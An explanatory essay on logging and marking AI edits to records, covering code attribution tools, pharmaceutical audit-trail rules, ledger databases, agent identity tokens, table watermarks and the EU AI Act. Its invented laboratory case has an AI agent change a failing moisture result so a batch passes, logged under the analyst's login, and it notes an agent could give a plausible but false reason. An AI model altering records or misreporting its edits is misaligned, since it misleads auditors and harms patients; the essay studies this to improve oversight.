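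Git AI's *Changelog* lists many ways the method has failed. When the makers of Copilot, Codex and Cursor renamed or added editing tools, the hooks no longer recognised them, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. In very large repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, so many computers tried to upload notes at once that some users' notes never arrived. In June 2026 Git AI also fixed cases in which squashes had put notes on the wrong commits. The developers found and repaired these faults, but a company that used the tool throughout would have gaps in its older records and no easy way to find them.

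Any such tool also has to decide whether to attribute a line to the AI or to a person when both have edited it. Git AI attributes the line to whoever edited it last, according to its *Compatibility and Limitations*. *Tracybot* (2026) describes software that compares the old and new versions of each changed block and continues to attribute the lines to the agent if the versions are more than 75% similar by a standard measure. This prevents a programmer who only renames a variable from being recorded as the author of AI code. But if a person introduces a serious error by changing one character in a long block, the record may attribute the error to the AI.

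Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed format for exchanging this kind of information between tools. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published it in January as a request for comments. A shortened record looks like this:

```
{ "vcs":   { "type": "git", "revision": <commit hash> },
  "files": [ { "path": "eligibility.py",
    "conversations": [ {
      "url": <link to the agent session>,
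      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": <model> },
      "ranges": [ { "start_line": 6, "end_line": 9,
                    "content_hash": <hash of these lines> } ] } ] } ] }
```

The information is much the same as in a Git AI note, with two additions. A contributor can be "mixed" or "unknown" as well as "human" or "ai", so a tool does not have to credit a line to only one of them when both wrote it. The optional content hash lets software find a block again after someone moves it to another file, as long as nobody has edited it.

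Agent Trace is much less complete as a working system. Cursor lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do after a rebase, so two tools could both follow the format and still lose different information in the same squash. The specification also needs tidying, because it requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but its examples use 0.1.0 and would fail validation.

Some developers already keep records this detailed. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with transcripts linked to commits and to the authorship of individual lines. These developers had all chosen to turn on a logging tool from Entire, another company, so the dataset shows that such logging is practical but not that programmers in general would accept it.

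### A ten-line example

Suppose Ana writes a six-line program that decides whether the agency can pay a claim. It checks only the diagnosis. She commits it as version A, then asks an AI agent to add the income rule, under which the agency pays only people with incomes below 1,300. The agent inserts four lines, and the file now has ten:

```
 1  from codes import COVERED
 2
 3  def eligible(claim):
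 4      income = claim["income"]
 5      code = claim["code"]
 6      if income is None:
 7          return False
 8      if income > 1300:
 9          return False
10      return code in COVERED
```

Ana commits this as version B. Git AI attaches a note with the entry "session_1 6-9". Her old line 6 is now line 10, and the tool still attributes it to her.

She then notices that line 8 would give the benefit to a claimant with an income of exactly 1,300, whom the rule excludes. She changes ">" to ">=" and commits version C. Git AI's rule now attributes line 8 to her and still attributes lines 6, 7 and 9 to the agent. Tracybot's rule would probably also attribute line 8 to her here, because its similarity measure counts shared sequences of words, and a change in the middle of such a short line breaks most of them.

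Before sharing the work, Ana squashes B and C into a single commit, D. The project's main history now goes straight from A to D. Git AI combines the two sets of attributions and gives D a note with the entry "session_1 6-7,9". The note is correct by the tool's own rule, but version B, with the agent's mistake, is no longer in the shared history. An auditor can't see that the agent got the boundary wrong or that Ana caught it, which was the best evidence that she had read the code. Line 8 also appears to be entirely hers, although she typed only one character of it. If the limit of 1,300 were wrong, the note would lead the auditor to Ana, who corrected the line, and not to the agent that first wrote the number.

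An auditor could recover the missing step from B and C if Ana had also uploaded her original branch and the agency had kept it. Keeping the branch is similar to keeping the AI's first draft of a police report, and just as easy.

The result also depends on which marks reached the shared repository:

| What happened | What an auditor finds for lines 6–9 of D |
|---|---|
| Hooks worked and Ana's computer uploaded the notes | The agent wrote lines 6, 7 and 9; Ana wrote line 8 |
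| No notes, but Ana kept an "Assisted-by: LLM" trailer | AI helped with the commit, in lines that nobody can identify |
| Git AI made the notes, but the upload failed, and there is no trailer | Ana wrote all four lines |
| Nobody installed the hooks, and there is no trailer | Ana wrote all four lines |

The last two situations look identical in the shared repository, but only the failed upload can be repaired, because Ana still has the notes on her computer and can upload them until someone wipes it. Git does not include notes in an ordinary upload or an ordinary copy of a repository, so the auditor also has to know that they exist and request them.

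Squashing on GitHub's website adds another difficulty, because GitHub then creates D on its own servers, where Ana's copy of Git AI is not running. The agency would need a separate process to carry the notes over. The commit's metadata won't help much. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 5,291 later changes to AI-written code and found that the listed committer was GitHub's web account for 4,693 of them and an agent for none.

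A hook that stops recognising the agent's edits could be worse than no hook. Suppose the agent's maker renames its editing tool the day before Ana asks for the income rule. The agent inserts the four lines, but Git AI receives no report of them. Ana then asks for another change, which the agent makes through a tool that the hooks do recognise. Git AI saves its usual checkpoint before this edit and, following the first step of its method, attributes everything new since the last checkpoint to a person. The log would then name Ana as the author of the agent's four lines.

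## Audit trails in regulated records and ledger databases

Programmers can choose whether to install tools such as Git AI, but since 1997 a US rule has required companies that make or test medicines to keep audit trails for their electronic records. An audit trail is a system-generated, time-stamped log of who or what created, changed or deleted a record.

Suppose Marta Keller, an analyst at an invented drug company, measures the moisture in tablets from batch 0417, which must not exceed 2.5%. She types 2.8 into the results database. An AI agent working through her account compares the entry with the instrument's printout and changes it to 2.3, so the batch passes. The audit trail might read:

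```
time:    2026-04-14T11:22:40+02:00
user:    m.keller (analyst)
field:   batch 0417, sample 3, moisture %
old:     2.8
new:     2.3
reason:  corrected against instrument printout
```

Everything in the entry is correct except the user.

### What 21 CFR 11.10(e) requires

Section 11.10(e) of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Controls for closed systems*) requires companies to use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" to independently record when operators make entries or take actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not "obscure previously recorded information", so the 2.8 has to stay readable after the agent replaces it. Draft One's log would not meet that standard because it contains no text. The company must also keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review and copy it.

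The rule does not mention AI. Its ban on obscuring earlier information applies to every change, whoever or whatever made it. The rule also refers to "operator entries and actions", so a company could argue that a program running in the background is not an operator, but the breadth of the ban makes that argument weak. The neighbouring clauses all assume human users. They limit access to authorised individuals and make individuals accountable for actions under their electronic signatures. Keller would therefore probably be accountable for the 2.3, but the section does not explicitly require the log to distinguish her edits from the agent's.

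Many companies may not meet even the basic requirement. In a blog post for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, Buta calls it one of the industry's most under-implemented requirements for computer systems. Many teams log who changed what and when, and assume this is enough.

The audit trail may also start too late to capture the AI's work. According to BioPharm International (2026), FDA guidance applies the electronic-records rules when a company keeps legally required records electronically instead of on paper, or relies on electronic records for regulated activities. If an employee drafts a procedure in a chatbot and pastes it into the document system, the pasted text might be the first version logged. BioPharm International recommends that companies be able to produce the approved record, the main source material, evidence of the review and the approval history. These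 would not include the AI's first draft unless a company counted it as part of the review.

In April 2026 the FDA sent Purolea Cosmetics Lab a warning letter about AI-written records. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the company had relied on AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control. The law firm AGG quotes part of the letter in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. In the quoted passage, the FDA cites the company's statement to investigators that it had used AI agents and tells it to review AI-written documents for accuracy, but does not ask for a label or log entry identifying them as AI-written. If a company did not disclose its use of AI agents, an inspector might never learn about it.

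### The EU's draft Annexes 11 and 22

The corresponding EU rules are in Annex 11 of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Regulators are rewriting it and adding an Annex 22 on AI, but Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described both annexes as works in progress on 25 November 2026. The drafts were open for comment from July to October 2025, and Annex 11 received around 2,900 comments, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), set a target of giving the European Commission both final texts in the last quarter of 2026. In June 2026, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027. Clinical trials will have their own annex on computer systems, and EMA expected a mature draft of it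 by the end of 2026.

The draft of *Annex 11* is more specific than the US rule. It comes from the Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft would require the trail to record the user and their role, the old and new values, and the time. The system would also have to ask the user for a reason whenever a value changed. No user could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing could switch it off, and switching it off would create an entry. Someone not involved in the work would review the trail, normally before the company released the batch.

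The draft requires the system to log "all manual user interactions", which may not cover edits by an AI agent that writes to the database through a software interface. The glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record from which someone can reconstruct how a record was created, modified or deleted. A careful company would follow the glossary, but one that followed only the clause on manual interactions could omit the agent's edits.

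PIC/S's *Annex 22* deals with the riskiest edits mainly by excluding the models that might make them. It covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models "should not be used" in these applications. If Keller's agent runs on a language model, the company shouldn't let it change a result that decides whether a batch passes. A fixed program that reads numbers from printouts could be acceptable.

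The draft does not require log entries to identify values as AI output for the models it permits. Its closest requirement covers models that help people make decisions. If the company tested such a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, it must keep records of that process. The company must also document every change to the model, so an auditor who knew that AI had made an entry could use the entry's date to find which version was running.

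Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, gives a practical reason to identify AI output in the log. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and the quality team approved each rating. Reviewers noticed that one site never received a high rating only after they put several months of ratings together. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. If the log had named only the approvers, an investigator could still have found the pattern but might have blamed lenient staff.

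The final text of Annex 22 may drop the draft's exclusion of language models. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari, and Paris reports that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. EMA held a workshop on the issue on 30 June and 1 July. The questions listed on its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, include whether current safeguards are good enough for auditability and traceability. If the final text allows language models, the lack of a rule on logging their edits will matter much more.

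### How a published hash exposes a rewritten log

A ban on editing the audit trail is hard to enforce against an administrator who controls the server. Cryptography can't stop that person from rewriting an entry, but it can make the change detectable. The method starts with an append-only log, in which the system adds new entries and never alters old ones. The system computes a hash of each entry and combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. With four entries, it looks like this:

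```
                  root = H(AB, CD)
                 /                \
        AB = H(A, B)            CD = H(C, D)
         /      \                /      \
   A = H(1)   B = H(2)     C = H(3)   D = H(4)
```

The company then publishes the root or deposits it with someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a time-stamping service. Suppose entry 3 is the change from 2.8 to 2.3. If an administrator later alters it, C, CD and the root all change, and the new root no longer matches the original. With a modern hash function, it is not feasible to find a different entry with the same hash.

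The tree also lets the company prove that entry 3 is in the log without handing over the rest. The company gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For one entry among a million, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for one of the laboratory notebook's 7,710 writes would take 13 hashes. A hash chain like the one in *AuditWeave* detects tampering just as well, but in a log of a million entries, an auditor might have to recompute up to a million hashes to connect an old entry to the latest one.

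The log keeps growing, so the company publishes a new root regularly. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones added at the end. Without that check, the company could create a second log with an altered history and publish its root instead.

### Microsoft's ledger tables

Some databases do this work themselves. Microsoft's SQL Server and Azure SQL Database offer ledger tables, which a developer can create almost like ordinary ones:

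```
CREATE TABLE Results (
    sample_id  varchar(20) PRIMARY KEY,
    moisture   decimal(4,1) )
WITH (SYSTEM_VERSIONING = ON, LEDGER = ON);
```

When someone updates a row, the database moves the old version to a history table. It hashes the row versions that each transaction creates or replaces, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It then groups the transactions into blocks, builds another tree over each block, and includes the previous block's hash in the next one. The hash of the latest block, which Microsoft calls a digest, serves as the published root. The database can automatically send digests to storage where nobody can overwrite them.

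A built-in view lists the history of each row. Combined with the database's list of transactions, it would show the moisture result like this:

| Moisture | Operation | Transaction | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Insert | 5012 | m.keller |
| 2.8 | Delete | 5020 | m.keller |
| 2.3 | Insert | 5020 | m.keller |

The ledger records an update as a deletion and an insertion, so it keeps both the old and new values. An administrator can still change the result with an ordinary command, but the change will appear in the history under the administrator's login. If the administrator edits the database files directly, a verification command will report that the stored data no longer matches the digest.

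The ledger does not require a reason for a change, so a drug company would have to add a column for one to meet the EU draft. The company also has to run the verification, because a database with correct digests could still contain altered results for years if nobody checks the digests.

### What a matching root proves

Suppose the company deposits a root at noon on 14 April 2026 and an auditor finds in 2029 that the log still matches it. If the hash function is sound and the auditor has the genuine root, the auditor knows that since the deposit nobody has altered or removed the entries the root covers, or inserted others among them.

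The match does not rule out changes made before noon. Keller's entry is from 11:22, so an administrator had 38 minutes to rewrite it and recompute the tree. Publishing a root every minute would shorten this window. The entry's timestamp also comes from the company's own clock, so the deposit proves only that the entry existed by noon.

The match also doesn't prove that the log is complete. A ledger table, with or without a Merkle tree, records only changes to that table. It doesn't record results that staff keep in a spreadsheet, or corrections an agent makes to a figure before sending it to the database.

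The entry can also be false. If the agent misread the printout and the true value was 2.8, the ledger will preserve the wrong correction. The reason field needs particular caution because an agent can produce a plausible reason for every change. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. If the printout reads 2.3, it supports the new value, but an auditor can't infer that the agent read the printout. The agent might have changed the figure because it had learned that batches usually pass.

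### When the log names the wrong author

The login column is the most serious weakness for AI edits. It contains m.keller for all three operations, although the agent performed two of them. The hashes can reveal later changes to the login entries, but not that two of them were wrong from the start.

The problem can be worse in an ordinary business application, which often connects to the database through a single login for all its users. The ledger then records only the application, unless the developer also saves the user's name in the table.

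*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on how organisations identify AI agents. It cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let them inherit people's credentials. The EU draft describes shared accounts that can change data as "a violation of data integrity", so a drug company could hardly defend a shared key for its results database. The draft also specifies "unique and personal accounts", which leaves open whether an agent should have one.

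Giving the agent its own account is the simplest improvement. The log would then read "lab-agent", and an auditor could list every change it made. But it would no longer show whose work the agent was doing. A delegated credential can record both. When Keller starts the agent, the company's login system issues a short-lived token, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
{ "sub":   "m.keller",
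  "act":   { "sub": "lab-agent" },
  "scope": "correct-results",
  "exp":   <ten minutes from now> }
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, "act" identifies the agent as the actor, and the scope limits what the agent may do. If the database copies both names into the log, the entry corresponds to PROV's *actedOnBehalfOf*, and neither one records approval.

Approval needs a separate step. Under the EU draft, a user would have to log in again to sign a record, so an agent without Keller's password could not sign for her. If anyone changed a signed record, it would have to appear as unsigned, so an agent that altered the moisture result after Keller signed it could not leave her signature on the new value.

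### Gaps in agent identity

An account name such as "lab-agent" doesn't identify the model or instructions behind an edit, because the company could change either while the name stayed the same. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the trained model, the agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools), and the running copy of the software. A short-lived certificate can identify the running copy, but they point out that it doesn't guarantee what that copy will do. The log would therefore need the model version and a reference to the instructions, or a reliable link to the company's change records.

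Delegation gets harder when agents use other agents. Suppose Keller's agent asks a second agent to read the printout, and the second asks a third to write the correction. Each step should pass on the same permissions or fewer, and an auditor should be able to trace the chain back to Keller. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0, the standard most widely used for such tokens, handles a single step well but not a chain, and that no deployed standard verifies the whole chain. They consider a proposal from the OpenID Foundation too slow for autonomous agents because it relies on asking a person for consent. In the laboratory notebook, the AI programs made entries faster than anyone could have approved them.

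The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on the problem with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre. Otsuka and colleagues write that the paper sets out five focus areas and points in the right direction, but gives practitioners no guidance on implementation. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, proposes credentials with two identities, but the draft's security sections are unfinished.

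Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone will not close these gaps. That seems right for agents that pass work between organisations, but too pessimistic for a laboratory with one agent and one database, where a single delegation is enough and existing software can record it.

Two problems would remain even in that laboratory. Some agents operate a computer's screen and keyboard, so one could use the results program while Keller is logged in, and the database would receive what looks like her typing. Keller could also tell the agent to enter 2.3. The log would then accurately name the agent as the editor, but Keller would have chosen the number. An auditor could discover this only if the company had saved her instructions.

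### Finding the log entry from an exported copy

If someone copies the moisture result into an email, the log stays in the company's database, so a careless export can't destroy it as it can a manifest or a field label. The log is also easier to keep, because the US rule requires the company to retain the trail with the record, and a Merkle root does not depend on a signing certificate that may expire after a year.

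The disadvantage is that the copy has no visible mark. Someone who reads "moisture 2.3%" in a report can't tell that an agent changed the value, or even that a log exists. To trace the value, an auditor needs an identifier, such as the batch and sample numbers, and preferably the transaction number. The sample number leads to all versions of the result, and the transaction number identifies the one in the report. With only the value 2.3, the auditor might find hundreds of matching entries for other tablets.

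An export program could print these identifiers beside each result and attach the log entry with its 20 hashes. A recipient who already had the published root could then check the entry without access to the company's database or any other results. Content Credentials don't allow this, because their single hash can't be checked against only part of a record. The company should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or a recipient might work out a neighbouring result by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

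## Watermarks hidden in the values of a table

When someone copies values out of a database, the audit log stays behind, and the field labels may too. A watermark would travel with the copy because it is part of the values themselves. Image watermarks work this way. Software changes thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

Tables have much less room for hidden changes than images do. In *Watermarking Relational Databases*, Agrawal and Kiernan (2002) pointed out that an image contains many redundant bits and that its pixels stay in place. The rows of a table are separate objects in no fixed order, and anyone can drop some of them or mix in rows from elsewhere. Many image methods also spread the watermark over the whole picture, which in a table would put an error in every value.

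### The Agrawal and Kiernan scheme

Agrawal and Kiernan of IBM designed a scheme to help companies that sell data recognise stolen copies. It marks only numbers that can tolerate small errors. For example, some wind measurements used in weather forecasting are accurate only to within 1.8 metres per second, so a smaller error does little harm.

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants to mark a table of 10,000 claims before giving it to researchers. For each row, the software does the following:

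1. It computes a hash from a secret key and the claim number, which is the row's primary key (its unique identifier). If the hash is divisible by 100, it selects the row, so it selects about 1 row in 100.
2. It uses the same hash to choose one of the numeric fields that the agency has approved for marking, and one of that field's low-order bits. These are the last digits of the number in binary. The lowest bit determines whether the number is odd or even.
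3. It computes another hash from the key and the claim number. If this hash is even, it sets the chosen bit to 0, and otherwise to 1.

If the agency allows changes only to the lowest bit of the income, three selected rows might look like this:

| Claim number | Income | Bit required by the key | Marked income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | 1,240 | 1 | 1,241 |
| 20583 | 1,105 | 1 | 1,105 |
| 20691 | 1,317 | 0 | 1,316 |

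About half of the selected incomes already have the right bit, so the software changes only about 50 of the 10,000, each by one unit.

To check a suspect table, the detector uses the key to find the selected rows again and counts how many have the expected bit. It does not need the original table. In an unrelated table, each bit has a one in two chance of matching, so about 50 of the 100 will match. The chance of getting k or more matches out of n is

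P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 75 or more matches out of 100, this is about 3 in 10 million. If the agency finds that many, it can be confident that the table came from its own.

Reordering the rows has no effect, because each mark depends only on the claim number and the key. Deleting rows does limited damage. If half are missing, about 50 marks remain, and 42 matches out of 50 would occur by chance only about 6 times in 10 million. Altering values works better, but someone who doesn't know which values are marked has to alter many of them. For a table of a million rows with only 100 marks, Agrawal and Kiernan calculated that altering 40% of the rows would have a 64% chance of defeating a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate. Rounding can also erase marks, but it makes the data less precise.

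### Watermarks for AI-generated tables

Recent research is mostly about synthetic tables, which a generative model produces to resemble real ones. A hospital might share one so that researchers can work with realistic data without seeing patients' records.

*MUSE* (2025) describes a generator that produces several candidate rows at a time, scores them with a secret key and keeps the one with the highest score, so nobody has to alter a value afterwards. This works because any of the invented rows would be acceptable, but an agency can't choose between several versions of a real claimant's record.

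*Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, TAB-DRW, that instead marks rows that already exist. It treats the values in a row as a signal, splits the signal into frequencies and adjusts some of them to follow a secret pattern. In tests on synthetic versions of five public data sets, the detector found every marked table of 1,000 rows and raised no false alarms. MUSE did equally well on four of the data sets but found only 78% of the marked tables based on census data. With 5,000 rows, every method in the comparison found every marked table. TAB-DRW lowered most measures of data quality by about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

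Zhao and colleagues also altered the marked tables before running the detectors. These are the average scores for the census data with 5,000 rows, including those for an older method, *TabularMark* (2024), which adds noise to selected cells. A score is the number of standard deviations above the result expected for an unmarked table, and the main detection tests required a score of 6.

| Change to the marked table | TAB-DRW | MUSE | TabularMark |
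|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Some rows deleted | 28.0 | 14.0 | 21.7 |
| Random noise added to numbers | 20.4 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| Rows reordered | 29.6 | 14.8 | 17.4 |

The TAB-DRW watermark survived all of these changes, but under three of the harsher ones, detecting it reliably took 300 to 500 rows.

A watermark can also identify who received a table. *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rows into groups and controls the groups' sizes. It compares 32 pairs of groups, and each pair encodes one bit, depending on which group is larger. The resulting 32-bit number identifies one of up to 1,000 buyers. In tests on four data sets, the method almost always identified the right buyer, even after deletions, insertions or alterations affecting 5% of the table.

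The watermarking method and its three competitors all failed completely when someone trained a new generator on the marked table and used it to produce a fresh one. Xia and colleagues argue that regenerating the table this way would make the data too poor to resell. In their own results, errors in queries and predictions rose by about 12% to more than 200%, so the argument holds for some uses but not others.

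*RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt it. On a physics data set, regenerating the table with a good model lowered its usefulness for prediction only from about 0.70 to 0.68 or 0.69, but made seven earlier watermarks nearly undetectable. Their detectors ranked a marked table above an unmarked one 50 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RaMark's detector did so 79 to 100% of the time, because RaMark hides a wave-shaped relationship between columns that a faithful copy has to reproduce. Che and colleagues tested it on only two data sets, and it works only on numeric columns.

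### Why a single field has no room for a mark

An auditor of AI edits often has only one field to examine. If each hidden bit matches by chance half the time, about 20 independent bits must all match to keep the false-alarm rate to one in a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A single field would therefore need about a million acceptable values for the software to find one that fits the key.

Few fields can hold nearly that much. An income recorded to two decimal places would have about 1,000 acceptable values if an error of up to 5 either way did no harm, so it could hold about 10 bits. A diagnosis code normally has one correct value, so it can't hold any. A yes/no field could hold one bit, but only if the wrong answer were acceptable.

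In the invented benefit claim, the income is a whole number, so it could hold one bit if the agency tolerated an error of one unit. The disability code, the date and the decision could hold none. The assessor's note has more room because it is prose, though her editing may damage a mark. A detector that relied on the one bit in the income would flag half of the incomes that AI never touched.

The watermarks that AI companies can add to a language model's text have the same limit, because they work by steering the model's choice between likely next words. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) gives a programming example: "import numpy as" is almost always followed by "np", which leaves the watermark nothing to steer. A model has just as little choice when it reads "ankylosing spondylitis" in a doctor's letter and fills in the code M45. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) treats some unpredictability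 in the output as a requirement for any watermark that is both undetectable and robust.

*Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* (Cui and Bi, 2026) reports an apparent exception, a method called STAMP that can detect a mark in a single value. STAMP converts the value to its relative position in the column, from 0 to 1, adds a secret random number, and converts the result back into a plausible value for that column. It saves the random number for every cell. The detector reverses the calculation and accepts a value if any of the saved numbers fits.

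A marked value always passes this test, but the detector tries a long list of saved numbers, so an unmarked value can easily fit one of them. Cui and Bi report no errors on single values in simulated columns of continuous numbers. But on data from a US health survey, the detector wrongly flagged 88% of single unmarked rows when the random numbers were small. Making the random numbers 16 times larger reduced this to 0.8%, still 8,000 times the one-in-a-million target. Larger random numbers also move the marked values further from the originals.

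STAMP also needs unrounded output. A yes/no field might have to contain 0.62, because rounding it to 1 would discard detail that the detector uses. Marking can also change the answers. In a simulated column split evenly between yes and no, the marked values had a correlation of only 0.68 with the originals. If an agency is going to save a secret number for every cell, it could just as easily save the name of the person or program that wrote the cell.

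### Watermarks that corrupt the record

Small errors that may be harmless in model training data can have consequences in an institutional record. If a watermark sets the lowest bit of a 5 mg dose to 0, the chart will show 4 mg. Moving a date by one day can put an application past its deadline.

The benefit claim has a similar problem. Suppose the agency allows changes to the three lowest bits of the income, and a claimant earns 1,296. Setting the third-lowest bit to 1 raises the figure to 1,300. The agency pays only people with incomes under 1,300, so this claimant would lose the benefit because of the watermark.

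Zhao and colleagues found that TAB-DRW changed the recorded gender in 26 to 33 rows of each 5,000-row table they examined. They consider this acceptable because the changes were rare and mostly affected rows whose other values did not clearly indicate gender, or suggested the other one. That defence is reasonable when the rows describe invented people, but for a real patient the new entry would be false.

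A regulated company that watermarked its results database would presumably have to log each altered value along with the original, as it would for any other change. Anyone who could read the audit trail could then find the marks and undo them.

### Identifying a table and identifying an editor

*Watermarking Techniques for Relational Databases*, by Halder, Pal and Cortesi, lists the purposes of database watermarks as copyright protection, detecting tampering, tracing leaks and maintaining integrity. Finding out who made a particular edit is a different task. In Agrawal and Kiernan's scheme, when someone updates a marked field, the software applies the owner's mark to the new value. Corrections by a clerk and by an AI system therefore get the same mark, which shows only that the table belongs to the agency.

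An auditor may still need to know where a whole batch of rows came from. Suppose the agency tests its software on synthetic claims and an employee accidentally loads 5,000 of them into the live database. If the generator watermarked the claims, a detector could confirm their origin even without any labels.

A watermark could also help to estimate how much of a column AI filled in. Suppose the agency's AI system sets the lowest bit of every income it reads to the value required by a secret key, and people enter incomes without any such pattern. If AI wrote a share s of the incomes, the share with a matching bit will be about

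m = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2m − 1.

If 6,250 of 10,000 incomes match, AI wrote about 25% of the 10,000, give or take two percentage points. The agency could estimate how many labels are missing by comparing this figure with the share of incomes that have an AI label. But the auditor could not tell which incomes AI wrote, because the matches would include about 3,750 that matched by chance along with about 2,500 that AI wrote. The watermark would also make about 1,250 incomes wrong by one unit.

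### Planted rows and fingerprints

Agrawal and Kiernan note that for centuries publishers planted small errors in mathematical tables to identify pirated copies. A modern version is the honeypot row, an entirely invented entry. If one of the agency's invented claimants turns up in another organisation's data, someone has probably copied the table.

Honeypot rows leave the real claims unaltered, but they put false claims in the register. Every program that pays benefits or produces statistics has to exclude these rows, and an insider with the list of exclusions could remove the rows before copying the table. Honeypot rows also don't show who edited a real claim.

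Invented claims are more useful to an auditor as a test of the labelling system. The agency could send 200 of them through its AI system, each with an error that the system should correct. If the system corrects all 200 and labels 180 of the corrections, the labels cover about 90% of the corrections made on that route. The test claims should stay in a separate copy of the system, or staff must delete them before any payment.

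Another approach, called fingerprinting, gives each recipient a slightly different copy of the table, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. *NCorr-FP* (2025) tests such a scheme against deleted rows and columns, altered values and recipients who combine their copies. It also discusses the risk that the detector might identify an innocent recipient as the source. For institutional records, the differences between copies are themselves a problem, because if a court and a claimant receive different income figures for the same claim, neither can rely on its copy.

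The agency can avoid altering any values by storing a hash of each field outside the table. The software computes the hashes with a secret key when someone saves a claim. The key keeps outsiders from guessing short values from their hashes. For 10,000 claims with five fields each, the hashes would take up about 1.6 megabytes. An auditor could later recompute them to find which fields had changed, including those with no room for a watermark.

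The agency would have to protect the key and the hashes for as long as it kept the claims, and update the hash after every legitimate correction. A hash does not identify who made a change. The auditor could learn that AI replaced M54 with M45 only if the agency had also stored the editor's identity and the old value, which amounts to keeping an audit trail.

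## What the EU AI Act requires to be marked and logged

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require logs of what an AI system did, but only if the Act classifies the system as high-risk. Some AI edits to institutional records need a log but no mark, and others may need neither.

### The marking duty in Article 50(2)

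The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as a company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty also covers output that combines AI-generated and human-made content.

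A benefits agency that buys such a system is a deployer. Article 50(2) does not require the agency to keep the vendor's marks when an employee copies text into a database. Deployers must disclose that AI was used in deepfakes and in some text that they publish to inform the public, but agencies publish few of their case files.

Article 50(2) does not apply to the extent that a system assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Depending on national law, this last exception might cover a European equivalent of Draft One. A police report that needs a disclosure and a saved first draft under California's SB 524 might therefore need no mark in the EU.

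Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. Providers do not have to mark older output. The AI entries in the invented benefit claim date from March 2026, so they would need no marks even if the agency were in the EU.

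### Numbers, short outputs and standard editing

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They may not formally apply yet, because the Commission said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after it had adopted them in every language. On 5 November, its web page for the guidelines listed all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines anyway.

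The European Commission defines text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and interpret. That would seem to include most database fields, but the guidelines then exclude several kinds of output:

- short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words and data labels;
- source code, including SQL and the comments that form part of it, so AI-written commits need no marks;
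- the output of internal analytical systems that extract and structure data without summarising it;
- messages between machines that no person sees;
- some strictly technical business output that only a limited group of staff will see.

A case note would probably not qualify for the last of these exclusions, because it is not strictly technical and the claimant or a court may read it.

None of these exclusions is among the Act's three exceptions. The Commission derives them mainly from the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to help people recognise AI content and avoid deception, and from the cost of marking. A critic could reply that the Act covers "text" without setting a minimum length, and that lawmakers could have added more exceptions. The Act lets providers take account of technical feasibility, which is a good reason not to require a watermark in a single number but doesn't justify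 exempting it from a label, since HL7's health records standard already has labels for single fields. The argument from purpose is stronger, because a bare income figure is unlikely to deceive anyone about whether a person wrote it.

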